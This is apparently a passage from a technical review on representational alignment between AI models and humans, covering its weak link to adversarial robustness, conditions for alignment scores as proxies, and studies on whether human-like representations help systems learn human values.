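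*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compares 118 models' scores on the 106 Brain-Score benchmarks with their accuracy under attack. The attacks came from AutoAttack, a standard set of four, with brightness changes limited to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 on a scale of 255. Average agreement with neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variance in robust accuracy. Average agreement with human and animal behaviour explained 7.1% under the weakest attack and had no significant relation to robust accuracy under the stronger ones. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.36 and 0.27, so the more aligned of two models would also be more robust about 60% of the time.

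The benchmarks vary widely around these averages. Many behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness under the stronger attacks. The best predictors mostly involved texture, such as how often a model classifies an image by shape when shape and texture conflict, or how well it predicts the responses of V1 and V2 to textured patterns. But with 106 benchmarks, some will correlate strongly by chance, so these predictors need to be tested on new models.

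Hoak and colleagues also didn't control for accuracy on the unaltered images. A model that misclassifies the original photograph will rarely classify the attacked version correctly, so any score that correlates with accuracy on unaltered images will seem to predict robustness. Their sample also includes several networks trained on adversarial images, and a few unusually robust networks can strongly affect a correlation.

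The relation is also weak in the other direction. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four classifiers trained to resist attacks, using 1,008 pictures made with an image generator. For each picture, two of the classifiers confidently chose different classes, such as lion and golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the same two classes, with ten people judging each picture.

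Each of the four classifiers agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. This gap makes the classifiers look worse than they are. Every answer agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers, so the average over all four had to be 50%. The classifiers' scores show only that none of the four was much more human-like than the rest.

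The fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers, none of which had helped generate the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Neither ordinary nor robust accuracy significantly predicted how often a classifier agreed with people. A sample of 17 may be too small to detect a moderate correlation, but Reznik and colleagues' results give no reason to expect that the most robust classifier will also be the most human-like.

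### What makes a score usable as a proxy

An alignment score is most informative when people judged images like those the model will be used on. In the learning tasks, the correlation was 0.54 when people had judged photographs from the same collection, but 0.35 when they had rated other photographs. The relation between alignment and few-shot learning was also weaker for images of clothing and digits. In their survey of representational alignment, Muttenthaler and colleagues recommend combining natural images with controlled ones that separate cues such as shape and texture, and testing on categories not used in the fitting.

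The judgments should also match the task in their level of detail. NIGHTS judgments concern pose, colour and layout, which probably explains why agreement with them was unrelated to performance on rules about food and animals. THINGS judgments would be a poor guide to choosing a model that identifies birds, because they are too coarse.

Ordinary accuracy is usually known in advance, so an alignment score is worth computing only if it adds to what accuracy predicts. If $s$ is the score, $b$ the useful behaviour and $a$ the accuracy, the correlation between score and behaviour among equally accurate models is

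$$r_{sb\cdot a} = \frac{r_{sb} - r_{sa}\,r_{ba}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sa}^2)(1-r_{ba}^2)}}.$$

Suppose the score correlates at 0.4 with the behaviour and at 0.5 with accuracy, and accuracy correlates at 0.8 with the behaviour. The numerator of the partial correlation is then 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0, so the score adds nothing beyond what accuracy already predicts. Sucholutsky and Griffiths made this kind of correction and still found that alignment was related to few-shot learning and, more weakly, to robustness to unusual images. The studies of adversarial robustness and interpretability need the same check, but six models are too few for it.

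A proxy can't separate models that hardly differ in performance. Hoak and colleagues used weak attacks because stronger ones can reduce accuracy to zero, leaving no differences to predict. The same problem arises when the alignment scores are close together. Avitan and Golan's simulations showed that small differences between reweighted scores are unreliable. AligNet training left all seven of its students between 59% and 63% on THINGS, so the score can do little to rank them.

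Different alignment scores should also rank the same model highest, but they often don't. In the learning tasks, one score correlated positively with the outcome and another correlated negatively. If two reasonable scores rank the candidates differently, neither should be used to choose a model without a direct test.

A correlation between alignment score and useful behaviour across existing models may not hold when a model is trained to raise its score. The correlation reflects how those models happen to differ, and training may raise the score in some other way. The human-aligned models in the learning tasks are one example, and the large CLIP model that lost 20 points of few-shot accuracy is a more extreme one. Anyone who optimizes a score therefore has to measure the useful behaviour again after training.

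No published score seems to meet all of these conditions. The relation between alignment and few-shot learning comes closest, since it was measured across 491 models and remains after controlling for accuracy. But many of those models are closely related, and only some methods of raising alignment preserved few-shot learning.

### Whether human-like representations help AI systems learn human values

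Some researchers hope that human-like representations will help AI systems learn what people value. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue for this in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. They consider inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers people's goals from their actions. Suppose someone takes a detour to avoid wet cement. An observer who doesn't distinguish wet cement from pavement might conclude that the person likes long walks. The paper analyses such errors formally and proposes inferring a person's concepts and values together. It also reports an experiment in which people reasoned about others in this way. *Concept Alignment*, a 2024 paper by Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, extends the argument to AI in general, holding that systems must share our concepts before anyone can try to align their values.

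Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested a related claim in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. One group of 200 people rated how similar the actions were, and another 200 rated them from 0 to 100 on morality, honesty, fairness and seven other qualities. The researchers then took a table of similarities from each of 20 language models and used its rank correlation with the human similarity ratings as the model's alignment score. These scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.40.

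A simple learning program then used each table to discover which actions people approve of. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose an action from a random selection and received the human rating, with a little noise added, as its reward. It had access to only 25 of the actions while learning. Afterwards, it had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback. Its predicted ratings for new actions were essentially

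$$\hat{y} = K_*^\top K^{-1} y,$$

where $y$ contains the ratings it has received, $K$ the similarities among the actions it has tried and $K_*$ the similarities between those and the new ones. If a table treats theft and buying coffee as similar, a good rating for the coffee also makes theft look acceptable.

Programs with more human-like tables usually chose higher-rated actions. For morality, alignment correlated at 0.63 with the average rating of the new actions chosen and at −0.69 with the number of choices rated below 50. For eight of the other nine qualities, the correlation with the average rating was between 0.23 and 0.61. For the ninth, how difficult an action is, alignment brought no significant benefit on new actions. Wynn and colleagues suggest that difficulty depends too much on the individual.

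The benefit of using human similarities depended on the task. When the program earned rewards for choosing actions with long descriptions, a similarity table based on description length worked better during learning than the human table. On morality, the length table did much worse, with an average rating of 44 compared with 80 for the human table.

These results are less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. The paper reports a correlation of 0.13 as highly significant, which is impossible with 20 independent models, so the calculation must have counted repeated runs of the same model as separate evidence. With only 20 data points, the correlation of 0.63 would still be clearly above zero, but the weakest correlations would not. The human similarity ratings may also partly reflect the answers to the task, because people comparing actions could easily group the thefts together on moral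 grounds.

Wynn and colleagues also had nine chat models play a version of the game in words, and the correlation between alignment and average rating was only 0.1. These models almost never chose an immoral action, which left little room for improvement. Developers had already trained them extensively to follow human preferences, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much human-like representations would help with harder moral problems.

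None of these experiments used a vision model or images, so they don't show that a high score on THINGS helps a system learn human values. The ratings came from English speakers in the United States, and all the actions came from one section of an existing ethics dataset. The program received a reward for choosing what people approved of, so the experiments tested how quickly a system can learn what people value, not whether it would act on that knowledge without the reward. Wynn and colleagues call representational alignment helpful but not sufficient.

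Researchers still disagree about whether human-like representations are necessary. In their survey, Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that such representations might prepare a model for more targeted work on its values, but note that aligned representations are neither necessary for aligned outputs nor enough to guarantee them. They also warn that human-like representations could make a model's output harder to tell from a person's, and that developers would have to decide which people a model should resemble.
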